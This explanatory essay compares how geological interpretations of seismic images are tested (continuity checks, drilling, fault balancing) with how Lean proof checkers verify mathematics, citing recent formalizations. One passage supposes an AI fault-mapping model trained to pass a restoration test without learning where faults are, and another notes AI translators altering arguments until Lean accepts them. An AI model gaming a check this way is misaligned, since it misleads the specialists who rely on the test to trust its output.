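| Facies | 16.0% | 15.4% | 0.440 | 0.448 |
| FORCE | 7.9% | 7.5% | 0.514 | 0.525 |
| GeoLink | 12.0% | 11.4% | 0.454 | 0.458 |

The checks made the labels slightly more continuous and accurate. Tao and colleagues call continuity "only a proxy rather than proof of complete geological validity". The same rock type often continues for some distance, so a label that appears at a single depth is suspicious. But a system that labelled an entire well "shale" would have no isolated labels and could still be wrong almost everywhere. A correct label can also be isolated, because the Facies readings are half a metre apart and a real bed half a metre thick might appear in only one of them.

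Comparing labels with several measurements gives grounds for keeping a thin bed, but Tao and colleagues describe these checks as soft too. The guidance on which readings suit which rock is expert knowledge, and the F1 score measures agreement with reference labels, which may contain mistakes.

### Drilling

A borehole brings up rock or measures it in place, so it can prove a prediction wrong more directly than restoration or a simulation can. But it is expensive and covers only a narrow line through the ground, so the choice of site is important.

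Suppose three interpretations predict that a layer lies at depths of 2,400, 2,430 and 3,000 metres at one site, and each prediction could be off by up to 50 metres. A borehole that finds the layer at 2,420 metres rules out the third interpretation but cannot separate the other two. At another site, all three predict 2,100 metres. Drilling there could rule out all three but couldn't show which is best.

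Drilling can only test ideas somebody has proposed. Butler, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Buckling and Localized Slip in Fold-Thrust Structures*, argue that geologists rely on too narrow a range of reference structures and so have underestimated the risk of misinterpretation. They blame this for "repeated drilling surprises" in exploration. An organiser who already has several boreholes can test predictions more cheaply by withholding the data from some of them, as Randle and colleagues did with expert panels.

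### Why several interpretations can pass every test

Geologists call a problem non-unique when more than one answer fits the data. In *Bayesian Balancing*, Oakley, Fisher and Cardozo (2026) studied this by using a computer to try many combinations of fault shape and movement and estimate how probable each was given the data. For folds that form ahead of a growing fault, they found that the probabilities can have several peaks, so two quite different faults might both explain a fold well.

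More data can help. In North Canterbury, New Zealand, Oakley and colleagues added the ages and heights of old shorelines that earthquakes and other movements had lifted above the sea. This narrowed the range of possible faults and let them estimate how fast the faults slip. The shorelines helped because they showed how much the land had risen in a known time, which the shape of the fold did not show.

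When no such data exist, Boyer suggests drawing at least two sections, one that balances and one that shows the geologist's best reading of the evidence, whether or not it balances. This uses balancing to find plausible alternatives rather than to pass or fail a section. Several may remain, as all five experts' interpretations of Macrae's North Sea image did.

The tests also depend on experts, who have to decide whether the rock layers kept their thickness, how fast sound travels through them and which interpretations to test. Two geologists who disagree about one of these assumptions can run the same test on the same drawing and reach opposite conclusions. But it is easier to find what they disagree about, and a measurement can sometimes settle it.

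These tests could still help a company that uses AI to interpret seismic images, although none of the studies here tried this. Suppose a model produces 100 fault maps, of which 50 are right, and restoration rejects 60% of the wrong maps and 5% of the right ones. Specialists would then have about 68 maps to review instead of 100, and 70% of those would be right.

The restoration test could become less useful if the company trained the model to pass it. A model can learn to draw faults that pass without learning where the faults are. Once every map passed, the test would no longer separate right maps from wrong ones. The company could keep another test, such as a comparison with a set of boreholes, out of training so that passing it would still be evidence that a map was right.

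### How proof checkers settle mathematical arguments

Mathematicians can sometimes use a computer to check an argument instead of relying on a specialist's judgment. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, and a program checks each one. This check requires no expertise in the subject. Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, includes a programming language for writing such proofs.

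Writing formal proofs used to take too long for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. AI can now translate published proofs into formal ones, which Hales says became practical in 2026.

In October, the company Axiom Math completed a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, such as the 24 ways to turn a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of other groups, and the classification lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days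 and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

The work exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that nothing is missing from the list. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The flawed argument had been part of the published proof for 40 years, but the theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

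A program can check every step of a mathematical proof against rules that mathematicians have agreed on in advance. Once it has done so, a specialist who dislikes the conclusion can no longer dispute the logic. Geologists have no equivalent check for an interpretation of a seismic image, because an account of how rocks moved can be logical and still describe something that never happened.

### What people must still judge about a formal proof

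Somebody has to check that the computer proved the intended theorem. Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A short version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that weakened a statement would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

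Anyone who knows Lean could spot the problem with zero. The classification is much harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 important lines of definitions, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general family. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully, but argues that the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a definition that was too broad could let extra groups onto the list, and the weaker theorem would still be provable.

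Readers also need to check whether the formal theorem is the one in the accompanying paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and according to the post, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, their proofs may differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. This proves the theorem but does not check the written proof.

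Checking a proof by machine also takes some practical work. The post's author could not compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean, the proof checker, has also had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking, so it needs to be checked too.

Proof checkers save specialists a great deal of work, though specialists still have to check the definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, group theorists have about one line of definitions to examine for every 7,700 lines of proof, and they can compare each definition with the published literature. A geologist deciding whether a layer kept its thickness four kilometres underground may have nothing to compare that judgment with.
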